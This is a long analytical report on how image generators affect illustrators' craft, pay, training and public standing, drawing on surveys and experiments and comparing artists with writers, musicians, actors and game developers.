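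The painters changed their minds partly because AI-generated pictures got better. Their average score for the statement that AI can reproduce some aspects of artistic style rose from 0.33 in 2022 to 6.43 in 2024. Over the same two years, their fear that AI would make artworks more alike fell from 7.40 to 2.57. Colleagues and clients also pushed them. In 2024, one painter who disliked AI art said he had "no choice" because his colleagues were already using it. Another said clients might ask why concept sketches were made without AI.

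Approval is a poor measure of craft loss, though. None of the twelve statements is about whether the painter still enjoys painting, feels skilled or finds the work meaningful. Someone who thinks generators are useful and unavoidable could give them an 8 and still miss the old way of working.

The copyright score is also ambiguous. It rose every year until 2024, when it reached 9.57, and then stayed there. The statement concerns the copyright and authorship of generated works, so a painter who wants to own the pictures she makes with AI would agree with it as readily as one whose portfolio a developer had copied. The rise does not necessarily mean that painters came to accept the tool while growing angrier about how developers had trained it.

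### Doubts in 2025

Between 2024 and 2025, the 14 painters' average approval fell from 8.07 to 7.57. That is a combined drop of seven points, which one painter could account for. The interviews are better evidence that doubts had returned. The painters no longer argued about whether generated pictures were any good, and talked instead about pay, being tired of the pictures, and what was left of their own part in the work.

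Five of them reported lower pay, fewer jobs or unemployment. Six found the polish of generated pictures monotonous, and one said that everywhere she looked the works had started to blur together. Yet the score for fear of sameness stayed low that year. Both results can be right, because the scored statement is about artists losing their individual style, and a painter may think her own style is safe while finding everyone else's pictures dull.

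The painter who told the researchers "I have no meaning anymore" had no clients and so no fees to lose. The appendix lists him as a non-professional in all five years. His is one of the few recorded cases in which someone lost meaning without losing income, though he may have been hoping for a career, since he had moved into concept design by 2023.

Other painters still used generators but had begun to limit what they used them for. They had worked with the software long enough to know which parts of a picture they minded giving up. Two said they would use it only for early ideas or references. One always painted some part herself, such as the character's face, and said, "That's where I feel my identity still lives." Another sketched by hand, had AI add the colour, then corrected and fine-tuned the result, and said this order kept the work meaningful.

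### Fifteen times the pictures

One painter's account shows how approval and resentment can grow together. She used to make one game concept drawing a week, which put her among the fastest in her company. In 2025 she said that she could make three a day with AI, but that her salary had "barely changed".

She used to make one drawing a week. At three a day, she now makes fifteen in a five-day week. Suppose her weekly pay is 1,500 yuan, both before and after. Her pay per drawing has then fallen from 1,500 yuan to 100, and a 10 percent raise would bring it to only 110. Her time per drawing has fallen in the same proportion, from a 40-hour week to about two hours and forty minutes.

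Her hourly pay is the same, so employment statistics would not show a change. She called the situation "ridiculous" because someone else had collected the whole gain. She is also in a weak position to ask for a share. A studio that wanted fifteen drawings a week once had to employ fifteen painters working at her old speed. It now needs only one, so the other fourteen may be competing for her job.

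This example is extreme. She said that she *can* make three drawings a day, but she may not do so every day or finish each one as fully as before. At one a day, her pay per drawing would have fallen to a fifth rather than a fifteenth. Even then, she would have only eight hours for a picture that used to take forty, and she probably has to leave the software many choices she once made herself.

Employers also have trouble keeping the gain. D&AD (2026), a British organisation that gives awards for design and advertising, says that 70 percent of agencies have not changed their prices although AI has made the work faster, and that clients have received the benefit. Unchanged prices alone don't prove this, because an agency that charges the same fee for fewer hours keeps the difference. The claim holds if clients now expect more work for the same fee, as the painter's employer did.

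### Who stayed and who was counted

Three of the 17 painters had left the study by 2024, but their departure can't explain the rise in approval. Even if all three had given generators a zero that year, the average would have been about 6.6. The researchers ran no significance tests, which estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. This hardly matters for the rise, since the average climbed by almost seven points while individual scores typically lay within a point or two of it. But without the tests, it is hard to tell whether the small fall in 2025 was due to chance.

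The comparison between professionals and hobbyists is much less reliable because it includes only five professionals and three hobbyists. The researchers left out anyone who had missed a year or changed status. By 2025 professionals averaged close to 8 for overall approval and hobbyists around 6. Professionals also worried less about falling demand, at about 2.5 against nearly 4.

That rule excludes artists who stopped working professionally. According to the appendix, two of the original eleven were no longer working professionally from 2023, and a third stopped that year but returned in 2024. The table of participants marks one of the first two as "attrition after 2022", but the paper quotes him in 2025, saying that a boss would naturally stop paying him 7,000 yuan for work that AI does in minutes. "Attrition" therefore probably means that he left the trade, not the study. The comparison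 covers only professionals who kept their jobs, and they may well think better of AI than those who didn't.

The researchers suggest that professionals adopted generators under economic pressure that hobbyists never felt. That is plausible, and hobbyists also have a simpler reason not to use them. They paint because they want to spend time painting, so they don't need software to save them that time.

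The study also doesn't separate the effect of using generators from other changes in those years, as its authors acknowledge. The software improved enormously, and colleagues began using it. In *Confrontation or Acceptance* (Zhang and Li, 2024), 20 first-year students at one Chinese university's art college described a similar path. Most disliked generators before trying them. When they did try, the speed astonished them, but they then grew frustrated because the software wouldn't draw what they meant. Those who became proficient, often through an internship or a large project, ended up more positive.

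Zhang and Li noticed that some students' views of AI had softened even though they hadn't used it much more. They suggest that these students had seen how little artists' resistance could achieve against the public's enthusiasm. That is closer to resignation than to approval, and a scale from 0 to 10 can't distinguish the two. Students may also have been more negative than their answers showed, because critics of AI were less likely to volunteer and those who did may have wanted to sound agreeable. Students usually didn't use AI for pictures they made for themselves, because they wanted to draw those by hand.

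### Making a picture with and without a generator

Experiments can compare working with and without AI more directly, though few have involved trained artists. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) reports in its title that AI use reduces "authenticity, love and other psychological benefits" in creative work. In its first study, 201 American adults recalled, in random order, one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. They then rated how authentic they had felt while making each, how connected they felt to it, their mood and their motivation. All used AI at least twice a week, so hostility to AI is unlikely to explain the result.

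The weakness is that people chose for themselves when to use AI. If they behaved like Zhang and Li's students, they wrote a poem for a friend unaided and used AI for a flyer. The poem would feel more authentic with or without AI, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work rather than the tool. The works could also come from any field, including writing.

Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) avoided that problem by using random assignment in *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art*. They gave 300 people in China, with an average age of 24, the theme of future cities living in harmony with nature. One group devised a concept for an artwork without any AI generation. The second chose from pictures that AI had already made. The third wrote prompts, picked styles, generated as many rounds of images as they liked and selected the final one. The third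 group rated their pictures as more creative than the second group rated theirs.

The ratings were consistent with a sequence in which people who helped make the picture felt that it was theirs, then felt more strongly that they had caused the result, then became more absorbed in the task, and finally thought more highly of the work. Wang and colleagues measured these feelings in a questionnaire after the task, so the experiment doesn't establish that they arose in that order.

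In a second experiment with another 300 people, participants with a middle level of AI involvement could revise prompts and choose among results. They rated their work as more creative than did people who only confirmed the software's choices or people who received only limited suggestions from it. This supports some artists' claims that directing a generator can be absorbing and can feel like their own work. It is much weaker evidence about craft loss, because nobody in the first experiment's human-only group had to draw. The whole session, including the questionnaire, took ten to twelve minutes, and participants were not selected for artistic skill. Most of them probably could not compare the experience with years of their own practice, as an experienced illustrator could.

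People can also feel in control of a tool without feeling like the author of its output. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) tested a prototype creative tool, with controls that users set before it generates anything, on only seven or eight people. Ratings averaged 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. Participants disagreed sharply about ownership, and one complained that the tool "inserted itself into my creativity". Better editing controls may therefore restore some control to artists without restoring the feeling that they made the picture.

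Professionals were just as divided in interviews. The seven who compared designing with and without AI had mixed feelings about whether designing with it was as fulfilling. For *Generative AI in the Applied Arts*, Andreou, Pereira and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who already used generators, including designers, art directors and filmmakers. One product designer said they reached the same outcome faster and that the mental effort had moved elsewhere. A media artist roughed out ideas in Midjourney and then painted them.

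That artist did the opposite of the Chinese painter, who sketched by hand and let the software colour. The painter who always did the faces kept a different part of the work. Artists don't agree on which part of making a picture is tedious, so it would be hard to design a generator that takes over only that part.

### Nobody has measured a decline in skill

No published study appears to have tested whether artists draw worse after taking up generators. Artists say they fear this will happen, often to other people, and researchers have argued that it is likely. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025), which concerns designers of apps and websites, argues that people who delegate early ideas to AI get less practice at framing a problem and less time for ideas to develop unconsciously. The paper presents this as a risk and does not test anyone's ability before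 and after using AI.

Researchers have measured such declines in other kinds of work. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of overlooked AI risks, describes a study in which doctors performed colonoscopies substantially worse after continuous exposure to software that assisted them. In another study in the review, people with access to generative AI understood code less well and were worse at reading and debugging it, without working significantly faster. The harm was greatest when they used the software passively, which is close to Sennett's complaint about architects who let the computer do the learning.

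Neither result applies directly to drawing. A colonoscopy has the same goal with or without the software, whereas an illustrator who directs a generator is doing a partly different job. Manual skill may also fade faster or slower than visual skill. The finding about code is probably more relevant to beginners, who have not yet acquired the skill that an experienced illustrator might lose.

Studies of design students come closest to measuring changes in skill, but they rely on what students report about themselves. *Pedagogical GenAI use and self-reported creative cognition in art education* questioned students in three waves about their own creative thinking, and *How generative AI becomes embedded in design learning* tracked students' confidence in their ability to learn design over 14 teaching days. Confidence is an unreliable guide to skill, since a student who gets a polished picture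 in seconds may feel more capable while learning less.

Researchers could test this directly without much difficulty by asking illustrators to draw the same brief by hand before they start using a generator and again a year later, then having judges mark the drawings without knowing which came first. A second group who had never used a generator would show how much people's drawing changes anyway. Randomly assigning people to the groups would be harder, because few professionals would agree to adopt or avoid a generator on a researcher's instructions.

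There is better evidence about skill transferring in the opposite direction, from drawing to prompting. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists with laypeople and found that expertise helps people use AI. Earlier research had shown that artists have better visual memory than other people, and the experimenters expected this advantage to carry over to generators if the software could respond well enough to a careful prompt. The result supports the photographers and illustrators who say that their training still matters.

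Illustrators who direct generators, like photographers who choose among generated variants, may rely on a skill that this work does little to maintain. It is unclear whether people could develop the same skill by judging and correcting generated pictures.

### Where beginners learn

In *The Cost of the Shortcut*, its August 2026 report on AI and creativity, D&AD warned that the junior art and design jobs that trained today's leaders are disappearing because AI does the repetitive work. May (2026), in *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*, quotes its explanation that "the tasks being replaced built something." Juniors who make many layouts, first drafts and mock-ups, and hear why a director rejects most of them, learn to tell good work from bad.

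The report draws on 197 conversations, averaging about 25 minutes, with creative leaders in 30 countries. Shutterstock Studios, part of a company that sells stock pictures, sponsored it. The leaders all learned by doing junior work, so they can describe what it taught them better than they can judge whether another route would have worked as well. D&AD recommends rebuilding junior roles around critique and cultural awareness, which assumes that people can learn to judge work with much less practice at making it.

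A second D&AD report, on early careers, appeared on 30 November 2026, and More About Advertising's *Creative roles change in the time It takes students to prepare* summarizes its main findings. Of 3,444 students and recent graduates, 43 percent said the role they had trained for only partly exists in the form they expected, and 65 percent thought the industry had become harder to enter. D&AD surveyed only 45 practitioners, of whom 64 percent (about 29 people) said AI had significantly changed junior roles where they worked.

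Those figures don't show how much of the change is due to AI. Graduates have probably always found that work differs from what college led them to expect, and without answers to the same question from 2019, there is no way to tell whether 43 percent is high. D&AD's foundation director mentions tight budgets alongside AI. American agencies also seem to be cutting back on beginners. According to MediaPost's *How Cutting Entry-Level Agency Jobs Impacts The Entire Industry* (2026), a report from the 4As, the agencies' trade association, suggests that agencies have ended the "apprenticeship model" through which the industry developed its leaders.

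A beginner who does find a job may get little practice drawing. Ain Moses, the Malaysian illustrator whose publisher had her write prompts, finished a graphic design degree in 2025. According to *Hired to draw, told to prompt* (Azmi, 2026), a report in The Straits Times, her lecturers said little about generators except to warn students not to use them for assignments. Ain hadn't worried about them either, because the pictures were poor. "I didn't think it could go this far," she said. Generators went from public launch to routine use at her employer in about the time she took to earn her degree.

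Azmi also gives broader Malaysian figures on job losses. Creative workers, grouped with people in advertising, marketing and public relations, had the highest rate of the occupations studied, with 1,087 job losses for every 1,000 workers between 2022 and 2025. Some people lost more than one job, so the rate doesn't mean that every worker lost one. An economist's study from June 2026 found that the risk of losing a job rose with exposure to AI among workers aged 25 to 34, which is Ain's age group. None of these figures covers illustrators separately.

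Art schools have to decide whether to teach the software and when. A professional whom Andreou and colleagues interviewed complained that schools still concentrate on oil painting and asked, "where is the AI course?" A graphic design lecturer in the same study wanted students to learn traditional methods first. Lasalle College of the Arts in Singapore set up a working group on generative AI in 2024, and teachers there and at other arts schools now say that the value of their courses lies in critical thinking and artistic judgement, according to The Straits Times' *How arts schools in Singapore are adapting to AI and grading creativity* (2026). Teaching traditional methods first is safer if expertise carries over from drawing to prompting, but students would spend years learning skills that employers may no longer reward.

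Generators could help beginners learn to draw instead of drawing for them. The American novices interviewed for *Exploring Opportunities to Support Novice Visual Artists' Inspiration and Ideation* wanted quicker access to reference pictures, a way to see how several references might combine, feedback on their work, and help with learning new techniques. The researchers built six prototypes to address these needs, using technology that can turn a finished picture into a step-by-step tutorial, and tested them with novices in workshops. Ain's employer would have had no use for a tutorial, because it wanted the finished illustration.

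## Whether the public values pictures made by people

Students who spend years learning to draw are counting on other people to keep caring who or what made a picture. Recognition is part of craft, and it depends on an audience that cares. Polls suggest that the public does care, but the way people look at, share and buy pictures is less reassuring for artists.

### What people tell pollsters

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults in June 2025 for *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*. Pew recruits its panel by drawing home addresses at random, which avoids much of the self-selection that weakens surveys of artists. One question asked respondents how they would feel if they saw a painting they really liked and later found out that artificial intelligence had made it. Forty-nine percent said they would like it less, and 48 percent said their view would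 not change. The share who would like the work less was 38 percent for a song and 56 percent for a news article.

People are more likely to ask who made a painting than who drew the picture on a packet of biscuits. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* covers work closer to what illustrators do for money. In a 2026 survey with Bentley University, 49 percent of Americans viewed businesses' use of AI to create advertisements negatively, 19 percent viewed it positively and the rest were neutral. But 79 percent had seen advertisements in the past 30 days that looked AI-made, so many businesses seem willing to risk disapproval.

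Support for labels is stronger. Verasight's *Clear labels for AI-generated content have broad support* reports that 71 percent of 1,509 American adults polled in summer 2025 favoured requiring clear labels on content "generated or heavily modified by AI", and 6 percent were opposed. According to Search Engine Journal's *Pew*, 76 percent of Americans think it extremely or very important to be able to tell whether AI or people made pictures, videos and text, but only 12 percent feel confident that they could. Respondents could favour labels without paying anything, and because both questions cover content of every kind, much of this support may come from fear of faked news pictures rather than regard for illustrators.

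When pollsters ask about art specifically, most people still prefer it to be made by humans. In *People still largely prefer humans to create content, not AI*, Ipsos found that about two in three Americans want people to make art, and that this share changed little as AI content spread. For *Ethics in Creative Production with a Focus on the (Italian) Public's Perceptions*, Micalizzi combined interviews and an experiment with a representative survey in Italy. People there often found AI works skilful and convincing but rarely regarded them as fully creative.

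Young people object most. In Pew's survey, 66 percent of adults under 30 said they would like the painting less, compared with 36 percent of those 65 and over. Gallup also found young adults the most critical of AI advertisements. This may encourage illustrators, whose future customers are now in their twenties, if young people react to actual pictures the way they tell pollsters they would.

### The same picture with two labels

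Experimenters can test those reactions by changing only what viewers believe about a picture. In the first experiment in *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, 119 people rated how bright, colourful, complex, emotional, skilful, inspiring, expensive and likeable they found 28 images in a range of styles. For each person, the researchers randomly labelled 14 of the images as human-made and 14 as AI-made. Because the labels were random, a consistent gap in the ratings had to come from the labels.

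Images labelled as AI-made scored 0.18 points lower on average. The effect size was 0.51, conventionally considered medium, but in this design it reflects how consistent the reaction was across people more than how strong it was. If individual reactions followed a bell curve, about seven in ten participants rated the AI-labelled images lower, and the other three rated them at least as highly. The largest gaps were in how expensive (0.45 points) and how skilful (0.30 points) the images seemed. These two qualities matter most to an illustrator's fee, though someone who thinks a picture looks expensive may not be willing to pay for it.

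*Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity* reports six experiments with 2,965 people, including representative samples of the US population. People rated AI-labelled art lower even when they couldn't distinguish it from human work, and even when they believed that a person had collaborated with the software. Viewers may therefore give artists like the Chinese painter who does the faces by hand little credit for their share of the work. Artists who avoid generators may benefit, since comparing human-labelled images with AI-labelled ones raised people's opinion of human creativity.

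*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (De Rooij, 2025) pooled the results of many such experiments. Across 27 studies, an AI label had a small negative effect on emotion and enjoyment, including how beautiful people found a picture. Across 26 studies, it had a moderate negative effect on meaning, which includes judgements of skill and intention. People also seemed to judge colour and brightness slightly less favourably, though only six studies measured such things. People seem to find less meaning in a picture they think AI made, but enjoy it almost as much. This matters more to an art gallery than to a company that wants an attractive poster.

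Dolan (2026) reports in *Bias against AI art is so deep* that bias against AI art was stronger online than in laboratories or galleries, and nearly disappeared in some settings. De Rooij told Dolan that many experiments present AI as an artist working alone, which rarely matches practice and may provoke a harsher reaction.

Older participants showed a stronger bias, the reverse of what Pew and Gallup found. De Rooij's search for experiments ended in September 2024, and younger people's opinions may have hardened since. Younger people may also tell pollsters they object to what generators do to artists, but still judge a picture by how it looks. An experiment in which the same people judged pictures and gave their opinions of generators could show which explanation is right.

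### Guessing who made it

Most pictures online carry no reliable label, so viewers have to guess whether a person made them. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed a test that the blog Astral Codex Ten ran in autumn 2024. Readers saw 24 well-regarded human works from the fifteenth century to the present and 26 pictures from image generators. The organiser had removed generated pictures with obvious defects. The median score among the 11,123 participants was 60 percent, ten points better than random guessing. They mistook 42 percent of the generated pictures for human work and 37 percent of the human works for AI.

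The test also asked people to name their favourite picture. Respondents thought a person had made their own favourite 77 percent of the time, while other respondents thought so of the same pictures 55 percent of the time. The gap was as large for AI-generated favourites as for those made by people. Chen and colleagues could not establish whether people enjoy a picture more if they think a person made it, or treat their enjoyment as a sign that a person did.

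Respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art did little better at avoiding it. Of the 1,106 in this group, 47 percent chose a generated picture as their favourite, compared with the 52 percent expected by chance. Four in five of those who chose one believed a person had made it. Blog readers who volunteer for such a test are not typical, but they are probably more alert to AI than most people. Their preference for human work seems sincere, but it often benefited pictures that only looked human-made.

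Generators have improved since that test. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Das found that American adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney about 71 percent of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54 percent of the time.

In Pavão's *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), 165 people trying to tell Midjourney v7 pictures of men and women from real photographs were also right 54 percent of the time. They spent about seven seconds on each image, and those who looked longer did better. In Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues' *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, more than 12,500 people playing an online quiz were right 62 percent of the time and better at judging portraits than landscapes.

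*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found much higher accuracy, with participants right 85 percent of the time about portraits by ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, both available in July 2025. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference. Pavão generated several versions of each picture and kept the most realistic, and argues that people who post generated pictures do the same. If so, the lower figures are closer to people's accuracy online. But those figures are for photographs, and someone who knows an illustrator's work may notice things a stranger would miss.

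### Ghibli pictures and "slop"

In late March 2025 OpenAI built a new image generator into ChatGPT. Within days, users were turning family photographs, film stills and memes into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used one as his profile picture. Brad Lightcap, then the company's chief operating officer, said that users had made more than 700 million images in about a week, though not all of them imitated Ghibli.

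Many artists were appalled by the 2025 AI pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli. Karla Ortiz, who had felt robbed of her reputation when a generator copied her own style, called the imitation exploitation. Opponents also shared a 2016 clip of Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, calling a piece of computer animation "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to a demonstration of a grotesque figure that dragged itself along the ground, so the remark is weak evidence of his opinion of the 2025 pictures, but it did express what many illustrators felt about them.

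The people who made these pictures had some regard for craft. They chose Ghibli because they loved films that animators had drawn largely by hand, and they saw no conflict between loving the films and imitating them for free. Pew's respondents had to imagine learning something unwelcome about a painting they admired, whereas a parent who converts a holiday photograph knows from the start that software drew the picture and enjoys it because the children are in it. Few of these parents would have paid an illustrator, so most of the pictures probably took no commissions away from artists, although some artists sell cartoon portraits of customers and their families.

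The craze also reached fewer people than it seemed to online. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 24 percent of Americans used AI to create images, up from 16 percent in April 2025, just after the craze began. Both figures are well below the 49 percent who told Pew they would like a painting less if it was made by AI, so many people who disapprove may not use image generators. But more people are making pictures with AI, while stated opinion has barely changed, according to Ipsos.

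Critics call the worst AI pictures "slop", a word for careless content produced in bulk, usually with AI. The word was common enough by December 2025 for the dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster to make it word of the year. One notorious kind of slop is the "Shrimp Jesus" picture that spread on Facebook. Russell (2026), in *Who Bears the Costs of Fake AI Images and Misinformation Online?*, illustrates the problem with a picture of this kind, which shows a haloed figure with a lobster's body.

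People who call a picture slop mainly object to its carelessness and to how many others like it there are, so the word's popularity doesn't necessarily mean that the public has taken the artists' side. Pye listed three qualities in the maker, judgement, dexterity and care, and these critics miss the care most. Someone who spends a week correcting a single generated picture could avoid the insult without having drawn anything, while a hurried human illustrator might not.

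### Proving that a person drew it

When viewers dislike AI pictures but can't recognise them, some of the dislike falls on artists who never use AI. Readers who took the blog test mistook about 37% of the human works for AI, though they knew that some pictures were generated and were looking for them. If everyday suspicion were a tenth as common, 37 of every thousand people who saw a hand-drawn picture would still suspect it was generated, and a few of them would say so.

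*When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (Revoy, 2026) reproduces dozens of comments from Reddit, YouTube, Instagram and Facebook by people who thought AI had made the comic artist David Revoy's drawings. Revoy draws everything by hand and publishes time-lapse recordings, but the accusations continue. He says developers trained AI on more than twenty years of his work without his consent. If generators have learned to draw somewhat like him, viewers who have seen many generated pictures may now mistake his drawings for generated ones.

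Software also mistakes human work for AI output. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Johanna Tarkela, an artist who had worked on her craft for decades, says she was "genuinely pretty upset" after a detection site wrongly identified her work as machine-made and people repeated it as fact. In early 2026, according to Woodbridge and O'Hare, YouTube's automatic system put an AI label on a stop-motion film that an animator had made by hand.

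One professional who answered Jiang and colleagues' survey had seen artists falsely accused of using AI and now recorded the making of most pieces as evidence. Another said that people online look at art less to enjoy it than to work out whether AI made it, and described "a lot of pressure and anxiety in proving you are a real person now." These are open-ended answers from a few people in a sample already hostile to AI, so they can't show how common the problem is. But the pressure they describe falls on artists who refuse to use generators, and surveys of lost commissions would not measure it.

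In some Chinese online communities where people commission digital art, artists suspected of using AI draw live in public trials to prove that they made their work. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes these trials, known as *AI duidu*. Earlier, suspected artists had streamed their work informally or shared the layered files behind a picture. Participants proposed improvements to the trials, such as having an online marketplace hold the money, using certified voters, and watching the artist in person to prevent cheating off camera.

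Suspicion may also influence what artists draw. A participant in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, had heard of fan artists adopting a more distinctive style to avoid being accused of using AI. But according to the study of Chinese trials, a sudden change of style can also look suspicious, so artists may feel safer repeating themselves. An illustrator who develops through difficult and unfamiliar briefs, as one of the New Yorkers described, would be easy to accuse while her work was changing.

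Technical checks are little help to these artists. In October 2026 Google opened a website where anyone can test an image for SynthID, an invisible watermark that some companies' generators add to their output. Novak (2026) notes in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the site recognises only pictures made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. A positive result can expose a generated picture, but a negative one can't clear an artist, because a picture from Midjourney would lack the watermark just as a watercolour would.

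### A premium for handmade work

Some artists hope that generated pictures will make handmade ones more valuable. One illustrator and printer in Jiang and colleagues' survey, who had gained customers, thought the flood of AI pictures had shown that "people do care about handmade things much more than one thinks". Respondents with a positive view of their future gave three reasons: that demand for human work would last, that AI's effects on their field would pass, and that they could adapt.

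Polls of buyers can suggest even stronger support for human-made pictures. According to Dunaújváros Online's *Többet ér az emberi alkotás az AI-nál* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 86 percent of respondents told ArtBridge that they would pay more for a human-made picture than for a generated one. The figure comes from a press release, and ArtBridge has an interest in the result. Respondents could say yes without spending any money, and the figure counts someone who would pay one percent more the same as someone who would pay double.

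Sales records would be far better evidence, particularly if they compared prices for similar pictures with and without a believable claim of human authorship. Without them, a rough calculation shows how much more buyers would have to pay for human-made pictures to keep illustrators in work. Suppose buyers of some kind of illustration spend £3 million a year, enough to pay 100 illustrators £30,000 each. If half of that money comes from buyers who don't care who makes the pictures, and they all switch to generators, the remaining £1.5 million would pay 50. If the remaining buyers paid 20 percent more, there would be enough for 60. To keep all 100 in work, they would have to pay twice as much as before.

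The figure of one half is invented. It is close to Pew's split over the painting, but the real share could be higher or lower. The figure also describes the public, whereas companies buy commercial illustration, and they will pay extra for a human illustrator only if they expect customers to notice and mind. Customers who can't recognise a generated picture can't punish a company for using one unless the company has to disclose it. Compulsory labels of the kind most Americans favour would therefore probably help illustrators more than the public's goodwill alone does.

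A voluntary "100% human made" label, like the one the wildlife photographer Marc Graf wants, puts the burden of proof on artists who make their own work. If the label raised prices, sellers would have a reason to fake it. Buyers would need someone to check artists' recordings and files, and checking costs nearly as much for a £50 portrait as for a £5,000 painting.

The premium is most plausible where the buyer is also the viewer and can meet the artist. Someone buying a print at a convention stall can watch the artist sketch. Private commissions and original paintings have similar advantages. Magazines, packaging and advertising mostly lack them, though some publishers insist on human work. Online, artists whose followers have watched them draw for years are best placed to charge more, but beginners don't have such followers yet.

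## The same complaint among writers, musicians, actors and game developers

Novelists, musicians, actors and game developers also say that AI threatens more than their income. If they describe the same loss as illustrators and photographers, that loss probably has less to do with pictures than with how people sell skilled work, though any differences in their complaints may show what is particular to pictures. Researchers have seldom asked several trades the same question, so much of the apparent disagreement between trades comes from how the questions were worded.

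### Novelists and translators

For *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (2025), the researcher Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published British novelists and 74 literary agents, editors and other publishing professionals between February and May 2025. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, 51 percent of the novelists thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 39 percent said it had already reduced their income. Some of that income came from other work. The median British author earned £7,000 in 2022, and Collett says most rely on jobs such as copywriting and translation, which are rapidly disappearing.

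The novelists objected far more to AI writing fiction than to its use for editing or research. Ninety-seven percent felt "extremely negative" about AI writing a whole novel, and 87 percent about it writing short sections. Forty-three percent felt that way about using it for editing, and 30 percent about using it to find facts. A third used AI in their own work, mainly for tasks they did not consider creative.

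Fear of losing income can't explain all of this. Since 85 percent expected AI to lower their future earnings, at least 12 percent, or about 30 people, hated the idea of AI-written novels without expecting to earn less. Some of them may have been angry about copying, because 59 percent of the novelists said they knew that developers had trained AI on their books. Others probably worried, like the historical novelist Stephen May, that AI will take the necessary "friction" and "pain" out of a first draft and leave a worse book. Christoph Niemann says much the same about getting stuck on a drawing.

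Translators have already lost much of the interesting part of their job. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 335 British creative workers, recruited through unions and trade associations. "I am no longer commissioned to produce work, but to review AI-generated content," one translator said. Another described correcting machine output, with no creativity, very little work and a third of the income of ten or more years earlier. Ain Moses, the Malaysian illustrator who became a prompt editor, had a similar experience within a year or so of graduating. Translators have had usable machine translation for longer than illustrators have had image generators, so commercial illustration may go the same way.

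### Musicians

Nearly three-quarters of British musicians think unregulated generative AI threatens their ability to make a living, according to *Brave New World?*, a campaigning report by five creators' organisations, which The Independent covered in *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers*. A survey by Moises and Water & Music had much more positive results. Among musicians who earned money from their work, 26 percent said AI had raised their income, fewer than 4 percent said it had lowered it, and 56 percent had noticed no change.

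Moises sells AI software to musicians, so its survey respondents were likely to be comfortable with AI. They may also have gained at other musicians' expense. Of the 1,021 AI users in the survey, about 20 percent said AI had reduced what they spent on studio time or session musicians, who play on other people's recordings for a fee. A songwriter who generates a bass line keeps the money a bassist would have earned, so the two could truthfully report opposite effects of AI.

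AI also seems to help musicians practise, which image generators rarely do for illustrators. Forty percent of the AI users said it had helped them learn more songs, and a quarter had learned new production techniques. A guitarist who learns a song with software still has to play it, whereas an image generator gives an illustrator the finished picture. The novice artists who wanted step-by-step tutorials instead had to rely on researchers' prototypes.

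The musicians' worries about craft are about live playing. Some at workshops run by Katell and colleagues said many orchestras already use recorded backing tracks alongside live players, which reduces paid work, and they expected AI-generated music to make this worse. One workshop participant wanted an assurance that AI would not make people lose "tangible skills like playing instruments", which is close to Sennett's claim that skill anchors people in tangible reality.

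### Actors and voice artists

Software that imitates an actor copies a face or voice, which belongs to the person in a way that a drawing style does not. According to the University of Glasgow's *Audiovisual performers under threat from AI and low earnings, finds UofG survey*, 19 percent of performers said they had been asked for images or audio to make a digital lookalike or soundalike, and 8 percent said someone had made one without their consent. The British Equity Collecting Society funded the research but did not control the analysis, according to the University of Glasgow's *Behind the Scenes* (2024).

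Performers often can't tell what a producer intends. One told Katell and colleagues that staff on the set of a superhero film sent actors into a room to be photographed, without explanation, and that two days later the studio did not call them back. The performer suspected that the studio wanted the pictures to generate crowds. A voice actor asked a company for a contract clause against voice cloning, and after some back and forth the company stopped replying.

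Actors complain mostly of impersonation rather than craft loss. The Stage's *On the brink* (2026) reports that an AI-generated performer called Tilly Norwood outraged theatre organisations in 2025, and that the Scottish actor Briony Monroe, who believes its makers used her likeness, is pursuing a case. Even if Monroe wins, she won't know whether audiences will value acting in ten years. An illustrator's style, by contrast, is learned, so copying it involves both her reputation and her skill.

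Actors are also better placed to resist than illustrators. The Stage reports that Equity's film and television members said almost unanimously in late 2025 that they were prepared to take industrial action over AI. A film needs its cast on set on a particular day, so a strike can stop production. If an illustrator refuses a job, the client can generate a picture that afternoon. Few of the artists surveyed by Jiang and colleagues belonged to a labour organisation.

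### Artists, programmers and managers in game studios

More than 2,300 people, just over half of them in the United States, answered the Game Developers Conference's survey for its *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026). Overall, 52 percent thought generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry. The share was 64 percent among people in visual and technical arts, 63 percent in game design and writing, and 59 percent in programming.

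The survey gives little evidence that image generators have hurt artists in particular, because artists' answers were close to programmers'. The gap between the roughly 370 artists and 390 programmers was five points, and chance alone could produce a gap of about seven in groups of that size. Rank made a clearer difference. While 7 percent of all respondents thought the impact was positive, 19 percent of executives did. Generative AI was used at work by 47 percent of upper management and 29 percent of people lower down. A senior artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired."

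Few respondents used AI for the work artists care about most. Of the 36 percent who used it in their jobs, 19 percent generated assets, meaning the pictures, models and other material that go into a game. That is about 7 percent of all respondents. Most of the users had it do research, write emails or help with code.

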